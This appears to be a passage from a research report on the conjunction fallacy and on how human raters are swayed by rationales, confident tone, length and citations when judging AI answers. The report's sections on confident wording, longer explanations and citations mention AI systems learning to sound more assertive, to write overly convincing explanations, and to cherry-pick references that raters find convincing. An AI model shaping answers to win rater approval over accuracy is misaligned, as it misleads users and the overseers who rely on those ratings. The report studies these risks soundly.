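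With 80 participants, the estimates are also imprecise. In the fuller analysis of the three scenarios with descriptions, the best estimate is that ten more points of support about double a person's odds of committing the fallacy, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about a fifth to a fivefold increase. Fisk and colleagues have good grounds for doubting that errors rise steadily with support, but their data are compatible with a substantial effect. They acknowledge that supported details produced more errors than probable ones in the 2013 experiments.

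### Were the supported details simply more relevant?

Chung, Dorst and colleagues (2025) challenge the 2013 experiments more directly in *The conjunction fallacy: confirmation or relevance?*. They point out that the supported details were also relevant to the topic or question under discussion, while the merely probable details were not. For example, a description of someone's violin degree raises the question of what they do with it, which "gives music lessons" helps to answer and "owns an umbrella" does not.

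To separate relevance from support, they ran two experiments that varied the 2013 design. They made the probable detail relevant without changing its probability or support. This is possible because a question can change the topic without being evidence about the answer. In an invented example, it starts to rain and someone asks whether O. might have an umbrella to lend. The question makes the umbrella relevant, but it doesn't make O. any more likely to own one.

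People committed the fallacy more often when the detail was relevant. In an early draft, Chung and colleagues described the resulting rates as comparable to those for supported details. In the published abstract, they claim only that relevance plays "an important role". Either way, something other than support can increase the error, and some of the effect attributed to support in the 2013 experiments may have been due to relevance.

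Relevance cannot easily explain all the earlier results, though. In Russo's question about the American man, "is obese" and "is not obese" both address whether he is obese, so they are equally relevant. If only relevance and probability mattered, the errors should have split roughly evenly between them. Most people who erred chose "is obese", the detail with support, although the negative wording of "is not obese" may have put some of them off.

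The surgeon scenario suggests the same thing. Being right-handed is arguably at least as relevant to a surgeon's work as being male, and about as probable, yet most of the errors were for "male", which had more support. These are two of several scenarios, and neither was designed to test relevance, but they suggest that support has its own effect, which relevance adds to or interacts with.

### Rating answers as guesses

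Dorst and Mandelkern, who later co-authored the relevance experiments, had already proposed a reason why relevance might affect probability judgments. *Good Guesses* (2021) argues that people in conjunction experiments rate how good each statement would be as a guess, and that a good guess has to be informative as well as likely to be true.

Their main example is Latif, who has been accepted by four law schools. Of past applicants with the same choice, 38% went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to NYU. One could sensibly guess that Latif will go to "Yale", or to "Yale or Harvard". "Yale, Stanford or NYU" would be an odd guess, even though it is more likely to be true than "Yale or Harvard" (70% against 68%). "Not Yale" would also be odd, although it is far more probable than "Yale" (62% against 38%).

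Dorst and Mandelkern explain this pattern with a formula for the expected value of a guess *p* as an answer to a question *Q*:

value of *p* = P(p) × J^(Q_p)

P(p) is the probability that the guess is true. Q_p measures how informative the guess is, as the share of possible complete answers it rules out. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its Q_p is 3/4, and "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, so its Q_p is 1/2. J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values being informative. At J = 1, only probability counts. At J = 10, a true answer that settles the question is worth up to ten times as much as a true answer that rules nothing out. A false guess is worth zero, however specific it is.

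| Guess | Probability | Share of schools ruled out | Value at J = 2 | Value at J = 5 | Value at J = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 3/4 | 0.64 | 1.27 | **2.45** |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 1/2 | 0.96 | **1.52** | 2.36 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1/4 | **1.05** | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| One of the four | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 70% | 1/4 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.30 |

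The best guess becomes more specific as J rises. It is "one of the four" when J is below 1.67, "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" from 1.67 to 2.80, "Yale or Harvard" from 2.80 to 10.25, and "Yale" above 10.25. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never the best guess, because replacing Stanford or NYU with Harvard makes it more probable and no less informative.

The best guess also depends on the question. If someone asks "Will Latif go to Yale?", the only complete answers are yes and no. Each rules out the other, so they are equally informative, and the best guess is the more probable one, which is no. If raters treat their task as guessing, the same rater with the same beliefs could therefore give different judgments when asked "What is the best answer?" and "Is this answer correct?"

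The formula can be applied to the violinist, though this calculation is not Dorst and Mandelkern's. Suppose people take the question to be whether O. climbs mountains and whether O. gives music lessons. There are four complete answers, one for each combination. "Expert mountaineer" rules out two of them, and "expert mountaineer and gives music lessons" rules out three. The longer statement is less probable but more informative, so it can be the better guess. "Expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella" rules out the same two as "expert mountaineer", because the question isn't about umbrellas. It is less probable and no more informative, so it can never be the better guess. This matches the finding that few people chose the umbrella, and it doesn't rely on support.

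This explanation fits the numbers less well. With four complete answers, adding a detail improves the guess only if the detail's probability, given the rest, is above 1/J^(1/4). If there is an 80% chance that Linda is a feminist, a J of about 2.5 is enough to justify adding that detail. Participants put the chance that a mountaineer with a violin degree gives lessons at only 35%, which requires a J of about 67. "Yale or Harvard" is the best guess only when J is below about 10, so if many people would settle for that answer, few can value specific answers highly enough to add the lessons. Yet 20 of the 30 participants chose the answer that included them.

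This is easier if people take the question to be what O. does with the degree, and have many possible occupations in mind. "Gives music lessons" then rules out much more, and a J of a little over 8 is enough. But nobody told the participants which question to consider, and an account is hard to refute if researchers can choose the question afterwards to suit the answers. The relevance experiments are valuable because the researchers set out to change what was relevant.

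The formula also implies that the umbrella at 67% should tempt people more than the lessons at 35% in those experiments, once umbrellas are part of the question. Both details rule out equally many answers, but the umbrella is more likely to be true. Comparable rates would not fit the formula unless support was also making the lessons more tempting.

The betting experiments are also difficult for Dorst and Mandelkern's account to explain, because a bet pays the same whether the winning statement is informative or dull. The dismay of the physicians who saw their mistakes is another difficulty. Dorst and Mandelkern can allow for some of this. They hold that people often make no mistake, depending on how the question is framed, and that when they do, it comes from the habit of guessing, which people rely on constantly in thought and conversation. If that habit is strong enough, it might persist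 even when people are betting.

### Guesses as pictures of the odds

People asked for a guess do seem to answer roughly as the formula describes. *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) describes experiments Quillien ran with Neil Bramley and Christopher Lucas, in which participants saw a box of twelve coloured balls and guessed the colour of a ball drawn at random. They could name between one and four colours. Naming all four guaranteed a true guess, so anyone who cared only about being right would always have done that.

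When people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box with three balls of each of four colours, almost everyone named all four. When the box held nine balls of one colour and one of each of the others, most people named only the common colour, which had a 75% chance of being right, even though naming all four was certain to be right. With a 6–3–2–1 split, about half named one colour and half named two. A trade-off between accuracy and informativeness fits these results well.

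Quillien, Bramley and Lucas propose a different account that fits about as well overall and better in one revealing case. They suggest that a guess sketches the whole distribution of chances. "Red or green" conveys that red and green are both likelier than the other colours, and people choose the guess whose sketch comes closest to the real proportions. For a box with five red balls, three blue, three yellow and one green, "red or blue" is a poor sketch, because it implies that blue is likelier than yellow. People should say "red" or "red, blue or yellow", and mostly they did. The trade-off account predicts that most would name two colours. (On Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, two colours are the best guess for any J between about 3.6 and 6.6.)

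In both accounts, people give up probability for something else. Support played no role in the ball experiments, since participants knew the contents of the box and received no further evidence. People can therefore prefer a less probable statement for reasons unrelated to support. However, Quillien's participants were *asked* to guess. There is good evidence that people guess this way, but it is disputed whether they do the same when asked which statement is most probable.

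Momme von Sydow has applied a similar idea to words like "and". As Fisk and colleagues describe his account, people judge how well a logical pattern fits a whole set of cases. If everyone in a group is both A and B, "A and B" describes the group perfectly, whereas "A or B" suggests that some people are only A and some are only B. "A and B" is then the better description, although it can't be the more probable claim. In von Sydow's experiments, people chose descriptions for various sets of cases, and their choices fitted this account better than its rivals, including support. Fisk and colleagues doubt that the account extends to the classic problems. Their participants gave Bill a 67% chance of being an accountant and a 30% chance of playing jazz. If the two are independent, "accountant who doesn't play jazz" covers 47% of the possibilities and "accountant who plays jazz" only 20%. The conjunction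 therefore describes the pattern badly, and on von Sydow's account people should not favour it.

### Correct reasoning with random errors

Unlike Dorst and Mandelkern, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts accept that people try to judge probability. They argue that people do this correctly apart from random mistakes.

In Costello and Watts's model, someone estimates a probability by recalling relevant cases and counting how many fit. Each case has a small chance *d* of being miscounted. If the true share of fitting cases is P, the average count is P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d. Rare things look more common than they are because there are many non-fitting cases to count by mistake. The error rate is slightly higher for pairs of claims because they are harder to check than single claims.

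This is enough to produce the fallacy. In the earlier invented example, O. has a 1% chance of being an expert mountaineer, a 0.4% chance of being a mountaineer who gives lessons and a 0.9% chance of being a mountaineer with an umbrella. With error rates of 10% for single claims and 12% for pairs, the average estimates are 10.8% for "mountaineer", 12.3% for the pair with lessons and 12.7% for the pair with the umbrella. On average, the person rates both pairs as more probable than the single claim, despite following the rules of probability and making only counting errors.

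Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. In probability theory, P(A or B) + P(A and B) equals P(A) + P(B). Random miscounting distorts both sides by about the same amount, and people's estimates come close to satisfying the equation even when the individual estimates are far off.

Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, object that people are still biased if noise pushes their judgments in one direction, so the model does not show that they are rational. They also think the 2013 experiments contradict the model. In the example above, the model predicts a slightly higher estimate for the umbrella pair than for the lessons pair, because the umbrella pair is more probable, but participants strongly favoured the lessons pair.

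According to Fisk and colleagues, Costello and Watts answered in 2016 that their model can produce the violinist result under certain circumstances, and that it predicts the rate of fallacies across problems better than the support account. A similar exchange concerned a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory but makes no claim about physics in the brain. In that model, considering one claim changes how a person judges the next, so thinking first of the likelier detail can make the unlikely claim seem more probable. Tentori and Crupi argued that the model couldn't explain why supported details mislead more than probable ones. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues showed in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory* (2015) that it could with suitable assumptions.

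These replies show that the violinist result does not refute either model, but they do little to show that either one explains it. The support account predicted that errors would concentrate on the music lessons, while the other two could be fitted to the result afterward. But a theory of the fallacy also has to predict how often people will err, and the support account offers much less help with that than the noise model does.

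### What each account predicts for a rating task

The accounts disagree about which added details should raise a rater's score, and the disagreement is easiest to see in a single task. Take the hot laptop again, and suppose that raters must estimate the probability that everything in an answer is true and can't check. The bare answer, a faulty memory chip, has a 10% chance of being true whether or not the laptop runs hot. Each longer answer adds one detail:

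- The fan is clogged with dust. The heat raises the probability of this from 15% to 35%, so it has support but is improbable.
- The screen has fingerprints on it. This is 90% probable with or without the heat, and the user did not ask about the screen.
- The screen has fingerprints on it, but this time the user also asked whether the screen needs cleaning. The detail is as probable as before, still has no support, and is now relevant.

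The details are independent of the faulty chip and of each other. The table was derived for this report from the accounts, and none of the studies tested this task. The averaging row gives both claims equal weight, and the noise row uses the error rates from the example above.

| What raters go by | Chip only | Chip and dust | Chip and fingerprints, not asked about | Chip and fingerprints, asked about |
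|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, without error | 10% | 3.5% | 9% | 9% |
| Support | Baseline | Above baseline | No higher | No higher |
| Average of the two probabilities | 10% | 22.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Relevance to the question | Baseline | Above baseline | Little or no higher | Above baseline |
| Value as a guess | Baseline | Above baseline only if J is very high | Below baseline | Above baseline even if J is low |
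| Probability, with random noise | 18% | 15% | 19% | 19% |

Quillien, Bramley and Lucas's account has no row in the table because their experiments were about guesses that list alternatives, and applying it to added details would require further assumptions.

The dust and the unrequested fingerprints repeat the contrast between the music lessons and the umbrella. If raters resemble the 2013 participants, they should score the dust higher, which would be evidence against averaging and, with these error rates, against noise. That result would not show whether raters were responding to support or to relevance. Comparing the two identically worded fingerprint answers would help distinguish these. Raters who go by support should score them equally, while raters who go by relevance or rate answers as guesses should prefer the one the user asked for.

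## Do rationales, detail and confidence raise ratings of wrong answers?

Studies of how people judge AI answers have mostly varied rationales, confident wording and length, and have not varied single added details like the music lessons. A rationale, confident wording or extra length can make people think better of a wrong answer, but that does not by itself show that they are making a mistake. The useful test is whether the added text helps people tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them accept more of both.

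### Better judgment or easier acceptance

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separately measures how well a rater distinguishes correct from incorrect answers and how readily the rater accepts answers in general. It assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression on the rater, who accepts it if the impression exceeds a cut-off. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect answers make a stronger impression than some correct ones. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and incorrect answers, in standard deviations. The acceptance criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the rater accepts answers readily.

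Both can be calculated from two percentages. If H is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and F is the share of incorrect answers that the rater accepts, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses these formulas to study when AI models choose to act, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same approach for people who accept or reject AI advice.

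In this invented example, a rater judges the same answers without a rationale and with two different kinds:

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Persuasive rationale | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Informative rationale | 69% | 31% | 0.99 | 0 |

With the persuasive rationale, the rater accepts far more answers, and the increase is as large for incorrect answers as for correct ones. With the informative rationale, the rater accepts more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones.

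Rationales can also do both at once. In the earlier example, convincing rationales came with 90% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones. A rater who knows nothing else about the subject and accepts exactly the answers with convincing rationales will accept 60% of the incorrect ones. But the rater's d′ will be 1.03, compared with zero without the rationales.

A lenient criterion can also be appropriate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and gives a formula for the best criterion. If nine in ten answers are correct, and accepting an incorrect answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, a rater should reject an answer only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely to occur with an incorrect answer as with a correct one.

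In most of the experiments below, researchers attached the same kind of text to every answer in a condition, right or wrong. The presence of a rationale therefore did not indicate whether the answer was correct, and only its content could help. Participants usually had no way to know this. Someone who has found that true claims tend to come with better arguments might reasonably expect the same in the experiment and be misled.

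### Arguments for answers people can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half correct, and earned a bonus for every right judgment. Separate groups of 25 saw the answers alone or with different kinds of text. The table gives the percentages Palod and colleagues found, with d′ and c calculated from them.

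| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| An argument for it | 74% | 58% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of incorrect ones by only 4. The model's full reasoning did not raise acceptance of incorrect answers at all. People became more lenient, but they also seem to have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. These results don't support the abstract's description of one-sided explanations and reasoning as "persuasive but not informative".

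Even that is uncertain. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so it could easily be off by ten points, and the difference between 14 and 4 could be chance.

Participants' opinions of the reasoning provide better evidence of persuasion. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of those they accepted were wrong, compared with 50% if they had accepted every answer. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers and judged more accurately. But participants decided for themselves whether the reasoning was helpful, and may have based that partly on whether they already believed the answer.

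Showing arguments on both sides looks promising in the table, where people accepted more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than when they saw the answer alone. A larger study found less benefit. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question an AI model about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and half of them first read an argument for each answer.

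People who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's preferred answer: the average shift would take someone from 50% to about 74%, compared with 83% for those who hadn't read them. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But the arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, or widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the model's answers in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people research the model's answers online, which made them more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

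In both studies, the rationale is the evidence and the answer is the claim, so they cover one of the three meanings of rewarding support. Neither study measured how much an argument should have changed the probability of the answer, so they cannot show whether participants gave the arguments too much credit.

### Arguments that lowered ratings of correct answers

People should be harder to sway on everyday matters, where they have knowledge of their own. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 commonsense questions from Social IQA, which covers social situations, and CommonsenseQA, which covers general knowledge. For the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument in favor and one against, each at most two sentences long, with instructions to be as creative as necessary.

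Raters scored each answer's plausibility from 1 ("impossible") through 3 ("plausible") to 5 ("very likely"). They saw each answer with the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 ratings. The comparison was with 1,000 ratings of the same answers without arguments, which Palta and others had collected for a 2024 study.

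| Shown with the answer | Social IQA, correct | Social IQA, wrong | CommonsenseQA, correct | CommonsenseQA, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for it | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) |
| Argument against it | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) |
| Both arguments | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) |

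Arguments in favour of an answer raised its rating by almost half a point when the answer was wrong, as one would expect if raters reward support, but lowered its rating when the answer was correct. For example, one question was where a teacher at an upright piano was explaining a song to her students, and the correct answer was "music room". With GPT-4o's argument that schools usually keep their pianos there, the answer's average rating fell by a whole point.

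The fall in ratings of correct answers is hard to explain if support simply raises ratings. Those answers started near the top of the scale, which would explain a small rise or none, but not a fall.

Palta and colleagues suggest that raters treated the argument as a remark in a conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people expect speakers to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. Someone who argues that an obvious answer is "plausible" therefore seems to imply that it is *only* plausible. The scale's wording may have made this worse, because "plausible" was the label for 3 and the correct answers had started above 4.

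The researchers fitted a line to predict how much an argument changes an answer's rating from the rating it got without one. For correct answers, the line predicts a rise if the rating started below about 3.5 and a fall if it started above. A correct answer that started at 3 would gain about 0.24 points. So an argument seems to lower an answer's rating because the answer is obvious, and correct answers are usually the obvious ones.

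There are other explanations. An argument can count against a claim if it is weaker than the rater expected, since a claim that is really true ought to have better arguments for it. This would rescue the support account, at the price of admitting that an argument *for* an answer does not always support it. The new raters may also have used the scale differently from the raters in 2024. If they avoided the top of it, correct answers would have lost points whatever the arguments said. Palta and colleagues reply that arguments against wrong answers pushed their low ratings lower still, so raters were not simply retreating to the middle. That's a good reply to the claim that the arguments did nothing, but a partial retreat could still account for the fall in correct answers. (Random error in the first set of ratings would also tilt the fitted line in the direction they found, because an answer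 that scored high by luck will tend to score lower the second time.)

Whatever caused the fall, the ratings became less useful for choosing between answers. Without arguments, correct answers scored 1.77 points higher than wrong ones on Social IQA and 1.94 points higher on CommonsenseQA. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gaps shrank to 1.03 and 1.05. d′ may have fallen by less, since it also depends on how widely the ratings vary, but one would not expect informative rationales to shrink the gap by over 40%.

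It is unclear how far this applies to raters who judge truth. The scale runs from possibility through plausibility to likelihood, so a rating of 3 is not an estimate of any particular probability. The "correct" answers are also the ones most people find most plausible, not checkable facts.

### Confident wording and factual errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, an earlier study of tone, did ask raters about facts. The researchers had language models summarise news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. In hidden instructions, they told the models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions were to use simple words, as if for a child, or technical terms and long words. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, a second marked specific errors, and a third judged how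 assertive and complex the writing was.

Tone can change what a model writes as well as how it sounds, so the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Compared with these checks, ordinary raters underestimated how often outputs contained factual errors, more so when the wording was assertive and less so when it was cautious.

The cautious outputs gave the most striking result. Ordinary raters thought that they contained more factual errors than outputs in the models' normal style, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters were therefore penalising the safer answers, apparently because they sounded unsure. (The cautious instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, but the researchers left refusals out of this comparison.)

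Complex language had less effect. Raters found about as many factual errors in complex outputs as in simple ones, although the researchers counted fewer in the complex ones.

The study does not test support in the sense of the violinist experiment, because an assertive tone adds neither a fitting detail nor an argument. At most, the tone is indirect evidence that the writer knows the subject, which is weaker support than a rationale. The comparison also relies on error rates, which can show that raters were too lenient with assertive outputs but not whether they became worse at spotting which ones contained errors. The researchers concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased.

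The study also showed raters some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. The factual accuracy of these outputs did not depend on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of what the user had asked. Raters still marked them as factually wrong more often. They may have taken relevance as a sign of truth, or a bad impression of the output may have affected all their judgments of it.

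When raters gave only an overall score, refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This may be because better outputs sound more assertive, but a reward model trained on such scores could easily learn to favour the tone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may make models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with this method, was more assertive than other models whose outputs raters considered equally good. Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores without this method, was the least assertive for its quality. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models differed in many other ways.

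### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people for the probability that an AI answer was correct, which makes this the closest study to the question of probable truth. They used multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and short trivia questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the trivia instructions told them not to look anything up.

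In the main experiment on wording, 179 people saw answers in nine styles. The model said it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", then gave a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, and short ones 24 to 34. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so people could not tell from length or tone whether an answer was right.

People gave answers a higher probability of being correct when the model sounded surer. They also gave higher probabilities to answers with short explanations than to answers with none, and the highest to answers with long explanations.

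Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct. They measured discriminability as how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the analysis moderately favoured no real difference. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25.

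This is the clearest case here of text that changes how readily people accept answers without improving their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal confidence separated the two much better than the participants did, at about 0.75 to 0.78, so it contained information about which answers were likely to be right that the explanations didn't convey.

The experiment does not show which feature of the longer explanations people rewarded. Longer explanations contain more arguments, details and words, and any of these might raise confidence. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people processed the explanations shallowly and relied on length. In Palta and colleagues' ratings, an argument's length had almost no relation to how much it changed the score, but no argument was longer than two sentences.

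The conjunction rule doesn't settle the matter either, because participants judged whether the chosen answer was correct, not whether every statement in the explanation was true.

Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that training on human preferences may have taught models to write overly convincing explanations, because people like detailed ones. Their experiment did not test this.

### When people can read the evidence

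Explanations seem to matter less when people can easily inspect the evidence behind them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or decide that it needed more research, and they could open two documents the system had relied on. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty.

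People used 76% of correct verdicts and 39% of incorrect ones when given an explanation of the verdict, compared with 73% and 36% when given none. The d′ calculated from these averages is 0.98 in both cases. The explanations may have made people slightly more lenient, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The documents probably explain why. Participants reported using them in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and all but three people opened at least one. In the group without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. So people may read less of the evidence when they have an explanation, although explanations did no measurable harm in this study.

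Participants were less discerning about the documents themselves. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to work out the sources anyway, from the format, the language and especially the statistics. One usually sided with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen identified the sources as respectable. The researchers conclude that the numbers alone made the evidence seem credible.

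These are participants' comments, not a measured effect of statistics on decisions. They concern how people judge the quality of evidence, which comes before judging how much it supports a claim, and they overlap with the problem of citations. The choice participants faced also differs from a rating, because someone who asks for more research may think the verdict is probably right but not certain enough to publish.

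### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have varied support and probability independently in ratings of AI answers, as the violinist experiment did for statements about O. The studies above add text to an answer and measure how its rating changes. None of them controls both how probable the answer is and how much the added text should change that probability, so their results don't show whether raters report the final probability or the size of the change.

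Such a test is feasible. The hot-laptop task would serve for added details. For rationales, researchers could build two sets of AI answers:

- In the first set, 80% of the answers are correct, and rationales accompany correct and incorrect answers equally often. An answer with a rationale is therefore still 80% likely to be correct, and the rationale gives it no support.
- In the second set, 10% of the answers are correct, and rationales accompany 90% of the correct ones and 15% of the incorrect ones. An answer with a rationale is 40% likely to be correct, four times as likely as before.

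Raters would first learn these rates by judging practice answers and finding out which were correct. They would then rate new answers with rationales from both sets. They should give higher scores to answers with rationales from the first set if they report probability, and from the second set if they report support.

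## What happens when raters judge answers by their citations?

Some developers have deliberately asked raters to judge whether an answer's sources support it. If an AI system has to quote its sources, this takes only careful reading, whereas finding out whether the answer is true can take expertise and a lot of research. A citation also gives raters something outside the answer to check, while a rationale without sources leaves them only the argument itself.

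### Two systems built on quoted evidence

OpenAI's WebGPT was an early system of this kind. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Contractors spent about ten minutes comparing two answers to the same question. They rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well supported and how relevant each claim was, compared the answers on several points, and then chose the more useful answer. They did not have to research the facts. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. The most important consideration in the final choice was whether an answer contained unsupported information, ahead of whether it dealt with the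 core question.

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the raters' final choice, so it never used most of this detail. For most of the project, the steps before that choice were compulsory in only 10% of tasks. They tried adding some of the other judgments, but this did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy. The reward model therefore learned from a single overall preference that combined support, usefulness and coherence.

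The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and used the reward model to pick one. Raters preferred its answers to those people wrote with the same browsing tool 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed all the citations and hired new raters, so the look of the citations can't explain that result.

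DeepMind's GopherCite gave each answer a single word-for-word quotation from a page found through Google Search. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters mark each of two answers as plausible or not and as supported or not, then choose between them. An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation, whether or not it was likely to be true. It was "supported" only if the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters were told to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false or if they needed further information.

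An answer can pass one of the two tests, plausibility and support, and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds there, and quoted a page containing that claim. Raters marked this answer supported but not plausible, since it doesn't explain why the seeds are on the outside. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave a date that was not in the lines it quoted. Raters marked that answer plausible but not supported.

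GopherCite's "supported" is stricter than support in the sense used so far, because the quotation has to be sufficient to establish the answer. A violin degree makes it more probable that someone gives music lessons, but it does not show that they do. The rule also applies to the whole answer, so adding a detail can only make it harder for the answer to pass, since the quotation must then establish one more claim. Raters who follow the rule should therefore not give the kind of credit that produces the conjunction fallacy, although they could still give it when choosing between two answers.

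GopherCite's best versions gave answers that were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from ELI5. Human-written answers to the factual questions scored about 84%. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions where its answers had the lowest reward model scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

### Backed by a source and still false

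Both teams warned that a system can choose its sources to suit its claims. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure encouraged models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". Menick and colleagues gave the example of an answer that cites one study but omits several failed attempts to replicate it. Their reward model received the chosen quotation without the rest of the document, so it could not detect what the quotation left out.

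They also found that supported answers were often false. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters compared the same answers, without the quotations, to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers were not literally true.

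The format was partly to blame. Few web pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Its raters assessed how trustworthy the sources were and accepted common knowledge without a source. This may have helped, but the two systems differed in many other ways.

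*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes another standard for judging citations, *Attributable to Identified Sources*, which deliberately excludes whether statements are factual. Raters first check that a statement makes sense in context, then ask whether it would be right to affirm "According to this source, ...". The statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out passes if the source gives his date of birth and the album's release date, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. The standard leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

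An answer can pass this test completely and still be false. Suppose someone asks when the local library opens on Sundays. An AI system answers "10 am" and links to the library's own opening hours page, which lists 10 am. But the library switched to noon last week, and nobody has updated the page. The table compares this answer with three others.

| Answer | Link | Looks sourced | Source backs it | True |
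|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | The library's outdated page of opening hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noon | The library's events page, which has no opening hours | Yes | No | Yes |
| 11 am | The same events page | Yes | No | No |
| Noon | None | No | No | Yes |

A rater who opens the links and scores answers by whether the source backs them will choose "10 am", the false answer. A rater who only glances at the links will see no difference between the first three answers, because all three look supported.

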